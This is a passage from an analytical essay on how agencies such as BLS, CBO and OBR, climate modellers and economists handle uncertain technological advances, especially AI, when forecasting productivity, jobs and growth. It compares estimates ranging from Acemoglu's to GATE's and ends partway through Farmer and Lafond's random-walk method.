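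BLS correctly distinguished digital cameras, which were already in use and spreading, from driverless trucking, which did not yet work well enough to sell and still faced several obstacles that would take an unknown amount of time to overcome. It misjudged how fast cameras would spread.

*How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) finds that BLS usually gets the direction of change in an occupation right but underestimates, by a factor of two to three, how much the mix of jobs will change. Technology causes the worst misses. BLS projected 23 percent growth in the number of data scientists despite early signs of demand, and the number grew by 553 percent. Retail sales jobs, which BLS expected to hold steady, declined after 2014.

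Some of Heppner's factor of two to three would appear even in the best possible projections, so it doesn't prove that BLS is too cautious. Part of each occupation's growth is foreseeable and part is surprise, and an unbiased projection contains only the foreseeable part. The typical size of the projected changes, relative to the actual ones, is then the square root of the share of variation that was foreseeable. If that share is a quarter, the projected changes will be half as large as the actual ones (√0.25 = 0.5), and if it is a ninth, a third as large. An unbiased forecaster would therefore show Heppner's factor if between a ninth and a quarter of the variation in job growth was foreseeable ten years ahead, which doesn't seem absurdly low.

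Testing for bias would require checking whether all the occupations that BLS expected to shrink by about 10 percent shrank by 10 percent on average, or by 20. The camera case suggests the latter, but it is a single case that BLS chose as an illustration. Heppner's account of office work is more informative. Secretarial and administrative jobs had been declining for a long time, yet BLS projected that they would stabilise. This was more conservative than the bureau's own rule, since extending the historical trend would have given a further decline. Heppner recommends that BLS demand rigorous justification for any departure from an established trend and publish ranges along with its single figures. The ranges would help even if the projections are unbiased, because a jobseeker who sees "+23 percent" cannot tell that such figures routinely miss by a wide margin.

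### CBO's tenth of a percentage point

CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes, so it cannot leave AI out for lack of data as easily as BLS can. In February 2026 it added a productivity adjustment for AI to its baseline. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, describes this as the first such adjustment. Over the coming decade, it adds 0.1 percentage point a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government and households. Dynan and colleagues note that CBO has not published any figure beyond that decade.

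CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI, as Bove (2026) reported in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*. This is consistent with an extra 0.1 point of annual TFP growth in nonfarm business. Because nonfarm business makes up about 75 percent of the economy, the extra TFP growth directly adds only 0.075 points a year to GDP growth, or about 0.75 percent of output over ten years. Higher productivity also makes new equipment and buildings more worthwhile, and the additional investment supplies most of the rest. Dynan and colleagues apply the same relationship to a larger increase, estimating that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth a year raises GDP by about 5 percent after a decade.

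One percent of output is half of what the year 9 breakthrough added in the earlier example, where growth rose from 2 percent to 3. It is also small compared with other influences on CBO's forecast. Even with AI included, CBO expects growth in potential output to slow from 2.1 percent a year until 2030 to 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036, because productivity growth slows.

CBO (2026) ties the allowance to wider adoption of generative AI, so the central case still contains no advance that depends on an undiscovered method. This follows the mildest reading of "do not assume a breakthrough."

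Some critics think even this is premature. American labour productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2019, and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Philip Luck, who wrote the CSIS analysis, argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their hours fall, which raises output per hour without any new technology. The industries that had held on to the most workers later slowed their growth in hours the most. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted this slowdown, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. TFP, adjusted for how hard people and machines are worked, grew by just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

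Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They also find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

All this is good evidence that AI isn't driving the current boom, but it is much weaker evidence about 2036. Luck's industry data end in 2024, and CBO's allowance concerns what firms will do with AI over the next decade, most of which could still happen even if it hasn't shown up yet.

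In the CSIS analysis, Luck calculates that federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected if the part of the productivity acceleration due to falling hours were fully reversed. He uses a CBO rule of thumb that a 0.1-point change in productivity growth moves the ten-year deficit by roughly $300 billion. The $2.2 trillion therefore corresponds to about 0.7 points of productivity growth, seven times CBO's 0.1-point allowance for AI. If AI contributed nothing, the error from that allowance would be much smaller, about $300 billion, or a little over 1 percent of the projected ten-year deficit.

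Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square, a news service, that if he were writing the forecast now he would include a bigger boost from AI than CBO did. He also said "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. These views are consistent, because CBO must publish a number even though nobody can know the right one, and ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.3. An earlier CBO report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, had described the size, timing and even direction of AI's effects on the budget as uncertain.

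The choice of which historical period to extend probably matters more than the allowance for AI. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* puts average US productivity growth since 1948 at 2.2 percent, while Luck's figure for 2013 to 2019 is 1.3 percent. Both are "historical experience". After ten years, output per hour would be 24 percent higher at the long-run rate and 14 percent higher at the recent one. The first level is about 9 percent above the second. That gap is nine times what CBO adds for AI, and it can arise without any stated assumption about technology.

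### Britain's long wait for a recovery

The OBR overestimated British productivity growth because it extended the wrong stretch of history. Productivity had grown by about 2.2 percent a year before the 2008 financial crisis. After the OBR began forecasting in 2010, it repeatedly assumed that growth would return to near that rate within a few years. Each time growth failed to recover, the OBR forecast a later recovery.

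The Office for Budget Responsibility cut its productivity forecast sharply in 2017. In October 2025 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, pointed out that the forecast had not changed significantly in the eight years since. In *Trend setters*, Christensen and Thwaites (2025) expected a downgrade that would force the government to raise taxes, even though the latest productivity data looked, if anything, somewhat better.

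The downgrade came in November. Moore, in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, gives the new path for trend productivity growth: 0.7 percent in 2026, 0.8 percent in each of the next two years, 0.9 percent in 2029 and 1.0 percent in 2030. Over those five years output per hour would rise by 4.3 percent. At the old rate of 2.2 percent it would have risen by 11.5. (The new path still slopes upward, so the OBR has not given up on a recovery, only on most of its size.)

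The OBR had assumed a return to the old trend rather than a technological breakthrough, but that return had no date either, because nobody had fully explained why growth had collapsed and nothing fixed when it would revive. A forecaster who in 2010 gave equal odds to arrival rates of 0.2 and 0.02 a year, as in the previous section's example, would have put the chance of a recovery within the next five years at 36 percent, then lowered it a little every year, to 21 percent after seven years without one. Holding an assumption for years and then cutting it sharply produces the same downgrade late and all at once, which leaves a finance minister to find the money in a single budget.

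Forecasters who revise late can also do so just as the trend is changing. Before the OBR cut its forecast for trend productivity growth, economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics called it "unreasonably pessimistic" to assume that productivity would stay almost stagnant forever, according to City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*. Using payroll data from the tax authority, they put annual productivity growth in the second quarter of 2025 at 2.1 percent, higher than the official labour survey implied. They also thought that AI could be the next general-purpose technology. Nothing in the OBR's method would prevent it from lowering its trend forecast, after fifteen years of forecasts that were too high, just before AI raised productivity growth.

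The OBR published *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper with a central forecast and alternative scenarios, alongside the November figures. The OBR found that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). It called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade.

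The effect of an extra 0.8 points of growth depends heavily on when it arrives. If growth were 0.8 points higher from the first year, output per hour would be about 8 percent higher after ten years than otherwise. If AI added nothing for five years and then its contribution rose evenly to 0.8 points in year ten, the gain would be about 2.4 percent. Most of that smaller gain would come after the November forecast ends, around 2030. A low central forecast for the next five years is therefore compatible with a fairly optimistic view of AI.

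### Carbon removal in climate models

Unlike these agencies, climate modellers built a technology that did not yet work at scale into their main pathways. Integrated assessment models combine an economy, an energy system and a simplified climate, and many calculate the cheapest way to stay under a temperature limit. By the mid-2010s most of their routes to 2°C depended on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, mainly by growing plants, burning them for energy, capturing the carbon and burying it. In 2015 the climate scientist Kevin Anderson counted 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 2°C, and 344 of them assumed that large-scale removal would succeed.

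The models favoured removal because they discount future costs. Suppose that taking a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air will cost $200 in fifty years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that counts as about $17 today. A model that minimises total cost will therefore postpone any cut in emissions that costs more than $17 a tonne now, and remove the carbon later. The calculation is correct if removal is certain to be available at that price, but the model has no way to represent the chance that it won't be.

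Anderson and Glen Peters attacked this practice in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions*, published in *Science* in 2016, calling reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If the technology fails, the world will already have emitted the carbon it was meant to remove, and a later generation will have no cheaper option left. They supported research into removal but wanted governments to plan their emissions cuts on the premise that it would not work at scale, which applies the rule "do not assume a breakthrough" to a plan instead of a forecast.

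Klaus Lackner and other researchers replied in the same journal that this would sideline options the world might badly need, given how little carbon it could still emit. Modellers could also say that they had never predicted carbon removal. Governments had asked what it would take to meet a target, and models often could not meet the strictest ones without removal. In 2018 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues tested that claim by giving a model other ways to cut emissions, such as changes in diet and faster electrification. These substantially reduced, but did not eliminate, the carbon removal needed to keep warming to 1.5°C. Earlier scenarios had relied heavily on removal partly because modellers had included few alternatives.

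Deployment has been slow since then. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a regular assessment by an international group of researchers, put removal by newer methods, including burning plants and capturing the carbon, at about 1.3 million tonnes a year. The scenarios call for billions of tonnes. Most of them place the bulk of removal after the middle of the century, so they have not yet been proven wrong, but a thousandfold increase on schedule would be difficult.

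The scenarios were conditional projections with public assumptions, but governments used them to judge how fast emissions had to fall. Once a plan depends on a technological advance, listing that advance among the assumptions does little to protect the people who have to live with the plan.

### What the rule does for budgets and for jobs

Keeping undated advances out of the baseline guards against a similar temptation in public finance. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects real GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year over the 11-year budget window. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026) compares this with CBO's 1.8 percent, which already includes the boost from AI. After ten years, the economy would be 12 percent larger on the White House path than on CBO's.

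By CBO's rule of thumb, an extra 1.2 percentage points of growth a year would reduce ten-year deficits by roughly $3.6 trillion, though the rule was meant for much smaller changes. CBO estimates that the 2025 tax and spending law adds $4.7 trillion to those deficits, so a government that could choose its own growth assumption could offset most of the law's cost on paper. The White House expects growth from its policies as well as from AI, so AI does not account for all of the extra growth. But AI is a convenient reason for optimism because nobody can prove a large estimate of its effect wrong in advance.

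An expected productivity boost from AI is already central to the administration's case for lower interest rates, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). But in Dynan and colleagues' account, CBO expects an increase in TFP growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same number of percentage points, which would offset part of the budget gain.

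A common baseline also lets Congress compare bills. CBO uses its economic forecast mainly to project the budget and estimate the effects of proposed laws (CBO 2025). If CBO had put the year 6 breakthrough from the earlier example into its baseline, a tax cut worth a fixed share of GDP would cost 5 percent more in year 10. The estimated cost would fall again if the forecasters changed their minds the following winter. Legislators would find it hard to tell whether an estimate had changed because of the bill or because of CBO's view of AI.

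Even a breakthrough that does arrive may help the budget less than a projection suggests. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised annual TFP growth 0.5 percentage points above CBO's assumption for thirty years, federal debt would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's long-term baseline, where it reaches 175 percent. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Thirty arise because, under current law or CBO's conventions, spending on things like pensions and defence would not keep up with the faster-growing economy.

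In practice, spending on defence and many other programmes has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP for decades, so legislators would probably raise spending and undo part of the improvement. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, likewise doubts that AI will produce the trillions of dollars in annual savings that would spare Congress hard decisions.

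Leaving the breakthrough out is cautious when projecting deficits, because its absence makes the outlook worse, but it can be reckless when projecting employment, because it can hide large job losses. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, TFP grows one percentage point faster each year than CBO expects, and all the additional income goes to wealthy owners of capital. The unemployment rate ends up 2 percentage points higher and labour force participation 4 points lower, which they summarise as a 6 percent reduction in the number of workers. BLS counted about 168 million jobs in 2023, so a 6 percent loss would be about ten million. Yet in the same scenario, federal debt is lower than in the baseline by 49 percent of GDP if the government does nothing to help the people who lose their jobs.

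A budget planner and an unemployment insurance planner would therefore want to be cautious in opposite directions, and a single central case cannot serve both. Dynan and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios because they consider doing so exceedingly difficult, so a planner can see what ten million lost jobs would look like but not how much to spend preparing for them. In his interview, Elmendorf proposed beginning with policies that do not depend on the number of jobs lost. He would put worker training and job placement first, because the country has had problems with both for decades, and he would offer help to anyone who loses a job, without first establishing whether AI was the cause.

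## What growth estimates assume about future AI

Every estimate of how much AI will add to economic growth depends on what its author assumes AI will be able to do. This assumption is rarely in the headline, but readers can usually find it in the method. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates and their assumptions. The estimates range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

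Two economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. They reviewed the work activities in over 900 occupations, assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale, and excluded physical and outdoor work. Someone who expects AI to reach level 6, or to work through robots, would reject the corresponding assumption but might accept the rest of the method.

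The Goldman Sachs estimate also has no starting year. The 1.5 points apply to the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, and the economists noted that earlier productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, once half of businesses were using the technology. Adding 1.5 points to growth from next year onwards therefore assumes a starting date that the economists did not give.

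### Acemoglu's calculation

The lowest figure in Cunningham's table belongs to Daron Acemoglu, and it is also the easiest to take apart. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in total productivity equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He needs three inputs, which Cunningham lists:

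- AI can help with about 20 percent of American tasks, weighted by wages.
- Firms will find it profitable within ten years to automate 23 percent of those.
- Where they do, they save 27 percent of the labour cost.

Labour is a little over half of what a task costs, so a 27 percent saving on labour lowers the total cost by about 15 percent. Of every $1,000 the economy spends on tasks, $200 goes to tasks AI can help with, and $46 of that goes to tasks worth automating. AI saves about $7 of the $46. Total factor productivity therefore rises by roughly 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. CBO's allowance for AI is almost the same when spread over the whole economy.

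People quote Acemoglu's estimate of the gain as either no more than 0.71 percent, from his April 2024 draft, or no more than 0.66 percent, from the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. If the other inputs are the same in both, these totals imply that labour makes up 57 percent of costs in the draft and 53 percent in the published version.

Both versions then lower the estimate to less than 0.53 percent, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person has neither, and Acemoglu expects AI to save less on such tasks.

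The age of Acemoglu's inputs shows what his estimate assumes about future AI. The 20 percent comes from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 with GPT-4 in mind. They count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, as Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. That study found that 23 percent of the tasks exposed to image-recognition systems would be cheap enough to automate, and Acemoglu applies the same share to language models.

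The calculation assumes that firms have ten years to adopt AI but that AI won't become able to do any new tasks in that time. This is the mild version of holding AI at its current level, which here means its 2023 level. It is a sensible way to estimate the economic value of GPT-4 and similar models. But Acemoglu presents the result as a prediction for the decade, which requires the assumption to be roughly true.

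### The same formula with more capable AI

The table shows how the formula's result changes if the freeze assumption is wrong. It starts with the 2024 draft's inputs and changes them one at a time, then all together.

| | Tasks AI can help with | Share worth automating | Labour cost saved | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's draft | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| AI can help with every task | 100% | 23% | 27% | 3.5% |
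| Every exposed task is worth automating | 20% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| AI removes the whole labour cost | 20% | 23% | 100% | 2.6% |
| One half for each input | 50% | 50% | 50% | 7.1% |

The share of tasks that AI can help with has the most room to rise, from 20 percent to 100 percent. But raising it that far adds less than 3 percentage points over a decade. Changing all three inputs together has a much larger effect because they multiply, so doubling each one raises the gain eightfold.

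More capable AI probably would move them together. A system that makes fewer mistakes can take on more tasks, leaves less for a person to check, and is worth installing in more places. That makes Acemoglu's result more sensitive to capability than any single input suggests. (The last row is only rough. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and it ignores both weak links, the tasks that would hold everything else back, and the extra investment that higher productivity would attract.)

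Economists also disagree about the inputs for AI that already exists. According to Cunningham, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence in 2024 and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that generative AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy. Multiplying those numbers gives 18 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 0.7 percent. Most of the difference comes from the share of the economy they expect AI to affect, which is 60 percent rather than Acemoglu's 4.6 percent.

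The agreement among low estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them share inputs or methods. A study from the International Monetary Fund and another from the Penn Wharton Budget Model both use the 23 percent figure from computer vision, and the European Central Bank's estimate follows Acemoglu's framework. The Penn Wharton estimate does let one input, labour savings, rise from 25 percent now to 40 percent over the coming decades, and it reaches a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. Four modest estimates may therefore represent fewer than four independent opinions, which a reader can check by tracing their inputs. The same applies to higher estimates, since the Bank for International Settlements took its 1.5 points a year largely from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his co-authors.

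### Models that let AI take over every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let capability grow without a fixed list of tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task up to a level of complexity called the automation index. This index grows exponentially at a rate that Korinek and Suh choose, in line with regularities such as Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years.

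The course of automation depends on how complex the hardest human tasks are. In the business-as-usual scenario, complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution. The share of tasks more complex than a level I is proportional to I^(−a), where a larger a means fewer very complex tasks. If I is the level AI can handle and it grows as e^(gt), the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to e^(−agt). That share falls by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero. The probability that an advance with a constant arrival rate has not yet come follows the same curve.

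In the scenarios that end in AGI, complexity has a maximum M. If the index starts at I₀, machines can do everything after ln(M/I₀) ÷ g years. Korinek and Suh chose distributions to match the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The growth figures below come from Cunningham and from Korinek's overview in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

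| Scenario | AI can do every task | Growth in output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | never | about 2% a year | keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | within 20 years | about 18% a year | collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | within 5 years | doubles every four years | collapse |
| Burst of automation, then a long tail | never | – | collapse, then recover |

Wages collapse in the AGI scenarios because machines become close substitutes for workers, so labour stops being scarce.

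The results depend heavily on the choice of M. Suppose the index doubled every six months, as the computing behind leading AI systems did for about a decade. The aggressive scenario's five years would bring 10 doublings, so it would be right if the hardest human task were about a thousand times as complex as the hardest task machines could do at the start. The baseline scenario's twenty years would bring 40 doublings, so it would need a factor of about a trillion. Nobody has measured this factor, so the 18 percent figure, which assumes Hinton's date, cannot be evidence for that date.

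Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a ten-year total, while Korinek's 18 percent is a yearly rate that would multiply output by more than five in ten years. Per year, the gap between them is over 200-fold. AI Frontiers calls it 25-fold, which compares the ten-year total directly with the yearly rate.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how fast AI capability grows. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, and there are more AI workers for each one. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

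In Potlogea and Ho's model (*AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025), the world economy may be growing by more than 20 percent a year by the time AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

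At Acemoglu's estimated cost savings, automating 30 percent of all tasks would give a one-time productivity gain of about 4.6 percent. GATE's result differs for the same share of tasks because its economic assumptions differ. Acemoglu's firms save money on a fixed amount of work, whereas in GATE the economy can manufacture AI workers, and the extra output pays for more of them.

GATE's dates are much less trustworthy than this relationship. With its default settings, the model projects that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The date depends on how much is invested in AI. GATE calculates what an ideal planner would do, and that planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho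 can't fully explain the gap, and suggest that investors may see something the model leaves out.

Critics argue that some of GATE's omissions make its growth estimates too high and others make them too low. The model leaves out robotics, delays while firms adopt new systems, and productivity growth outside AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

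### Gains from tasks AI cannot do yet

Erdil thinks that estimates like Acemoglu's are far too low. He calls 0.7 percent reasonable for improved large language models ("LLMs, but better"), but not for the AI of ten years from now. He argues that most of the future gains will come from tasks that AI cannot do at all yet, which estimates based on present uses leave out.

His best evidence is that earlier accounts of what AI could do missed later advances. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers might take over, reasoning that a programmer would have to write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning made that unnecessary within a few years. Economists then described AI as a prediction machine, which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not generative AI. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do leaves out answering questions, reading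 comprehension, making images, programming and mathematics.

For tasks that AI cannot do, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. We know that some algorithm can learn to do what people do with about 10^24 operations of training, because the brain does. AI developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10^45 operations. AI developers have used at most about 10^30 so far, and Erdil assumes that they will find the algorithm at a total somewhere between these two figures, with each power of ten equally likely. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to 10 percent in case his model is wrong, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because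 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Reasoning from human evolution has predicted well the order in which AI gains abilities. Eloundou and colleagues took the need for scientific skill as a sign that a task would be hard for language models. Erdil argued in March 2025 that AI should learn scientific reasoning early, because evolution did not make people especially efficient at it, and perception and movement late. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 fits his prediction much better than theirs.

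A forecaster can accept all of this and still object that the gains have no date. Erdil's 10 percent chance by 2030 is an arrival rate of roughly 0.02 a year. As long as computing keeps growing by the same factor, his method spreads the chance evenly over the years, so it gives no reason to expect the gains in 2029 rather than 2034. Even a forecaster who guessed in 2016 that AI would learn to program and do mathematics would still have had to decide when that would affect productivity. By 2025 AI could do both, and American TFP was still growing by only about 1 percent a year.

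The two sides differ partly because one is describing the median outcome and the other the average. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI's ten-year contribution is 0.7 percent, as in Acemoglu's draft, and a 20 percent chance that new abilities raise it to 7.1 percent, as in the last row of the earlier table. The median is 0.7 percent. The average is 2.0 percent, and almost two-thirds of it comes from abilities that do not exist yet. The forecaster would then be right to publish 0.7 percent as the central case, even though most of the expected gain would lie in new tasks, as Erdil argues.

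Judging by the history Erdil recounts, AI seems far more likely than not to gain some important new ability within ten years. The 0.7 figure can therefore remain the central case only if that ability would probably come too late, or spread too slowly, to raise output much within the decade.

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham attributes the range of growth estimates to disagreement about how capable AI will become. He says forecasters broadly agree on the economics of how AI spreads and how it substitutes for human work.

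His table partly supports him. The two models in which AI eventually takes over every task, GATE and the one by Korinek and Suh, project 30 and 18 percentage points of extra growth a year, respectively. The other twelve estimates range from 0.07 to 2.8 points, and several of them, including Acemoglu's, in effect assume little or no further progress in AI. But these twelve differ by a factor of 40, largely because they disagree about how many firms will adopt AI and how much those firms will save.

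Published estimates are a poor test, though, because their authors rarely say how likely they think their assumptions are. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about capability and growth separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts were paid by the hour. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, so the economists may not be typical, although Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

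Respondents estimated the probability of three levels of AI capability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone was using AI for it. The respondents then forecast growth in each scenario.

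| AI progress by 2030 | Probability (average economist) | GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 (median economist) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.3% |
| Taking all three into account | – | 2.5% |

Weighting the three scenarios' growth rates by their probabilities gives 2.5 percent, which matches the economists' overall forecast. That forecast therefore already includes the rapid scenario at its 14 percent chance. Without that scenario, it would be about 2.3 percent.

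Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expects 5.3 percent. Both are far below what Korinek and Suh or GATE would project for AI that can do nearly everything. According to a summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many economists explained their forecasts by citing the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

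Karger and colleagues then measured where the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from. They combined the economists' probability distributions into one and divided its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, into four parts.

| Source of the spread in forecasts of growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
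| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the level of AI | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy is therefore about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI, which seems to directly contradict Cunningham. But economists do disagree about AI, despite the 0.3 percent figure. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress anywhere from 7 to 20 percent.

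The share is small because economists don't think the speed of AI progress matters much for growth. Rapid progress raises their growth forecast by about one percentage point over the alternatives. Two economists who give rapid progress a 7 percent and a 20 percent chance, and agree on everything else, will differ by only 0.13 points in their overall forecasts. If both believed that rapid progress would bring 30 percent growth, as in GATE, the same disagreement would put them more than 3.5 points apart, a far larger effect than anything else in the table.

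The two findings can both hold, for different groups. Views about AI make little difference among the surveyed economists because nearly all of them expect the economy to absorb it slowly. Published estimates vary enormously with their assumptions about AI because some come from models in which full automation transforms growth. Karger and colleagues similarly say that Acemoglu's scepticism and growth theorists' optimism are partly reconcilable, since they apply to different levels of AI.

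The second half of Cunningham's sentence, that the economics is not in dispute, cannot be right. The survey's rapid scenario describes AI nearly as capable as the AI in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. The surveyed economists forecast growth of 3.3 percent under the rapid scenario, while Korinek and Suh's model gives about 18 percent. Timing explains some of the gap, because the survey's figure covers the years to 2029, but the economists' forecast for the late 2040s is barely higher.

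The exact shares may be off because the survey asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall, so Karger and colleagues had to treat slow and moderate progress as one case. Economists disagree a lot about how likely each of these is, with the middle half putting the probability of slow progress between 17 and 60 percent. A rough calculation from the published medians suggests that counting this as disagreement about AI would shift a little under 2 percent of the variance, which is too little to change the result.

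A bigger problem is that respondents may interpret "rapid" differently. If one pictures AI that barely passes the threshold and another pictures AI that goes far beyond it, the survey would record their different growth forecasts as a dispute about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found from the written answers that most respondents who departed from the description assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The conclusion would reverse only if about half of the 16.1 percent were misclassified. Respondents also saw charts of past growth as they answered, which may have pulled all the forecasts towards historical rates.

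Nearly four-fifths of the spread in the combined growth forecast, the largest share in the table, comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI. This matters more for a projection than the dispute does, because even perfect knowledge of future AI would leave most of the spread in place. The forecast's standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points. It would fall only to 1.36 if the economists learned that rapid AI progress would not happen, and it would rise to 1.98 if they learned that it would.

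## Extending a measured trend and stating its error

Forecasters can measure how fast a technology has been improving, extend that rate, and state how far such extensions have missed in the past. This gives them an alternative to assuming either that AI stays at its 2023 level or that it takes over every task. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this method on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and derived a formula for the size of the error.

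Farmer and Lafond begin by comparing the costs of electricity sources. After inflation, coal cost about the same in 2015 as in 1890, and nuclear power had become two or three times as expensive since its early years. But the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Coal could still have become cheaper and solar more expensive after that, so they gave their solar forecast as a probability. They estimated about a 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as they had in 2013.

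### A random walk with drift

Moore's law, in its general form, is the rule that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. The usual way to fit it is to plot the logarithm of cost against time and draw a straight line. (A change of −0.10 in the natural logarithm is a fall of about 10 percent, whatever the starting cost.) Farmer and Lafond instead wrote the log cost in year t as

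y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

This model is a random walk with drift, where μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K.

The straight-line and random-walk approaches give different forecasts after a shock. Suppose a shortage makes a component 20 percent more expensive than its trend. Someone using the straight line expects the price to fall back to it. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, and the price resumes its usual rate of decline from the higher level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

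To make a forecast, they average the last m yearly changes and apply that average for τ more years. The expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

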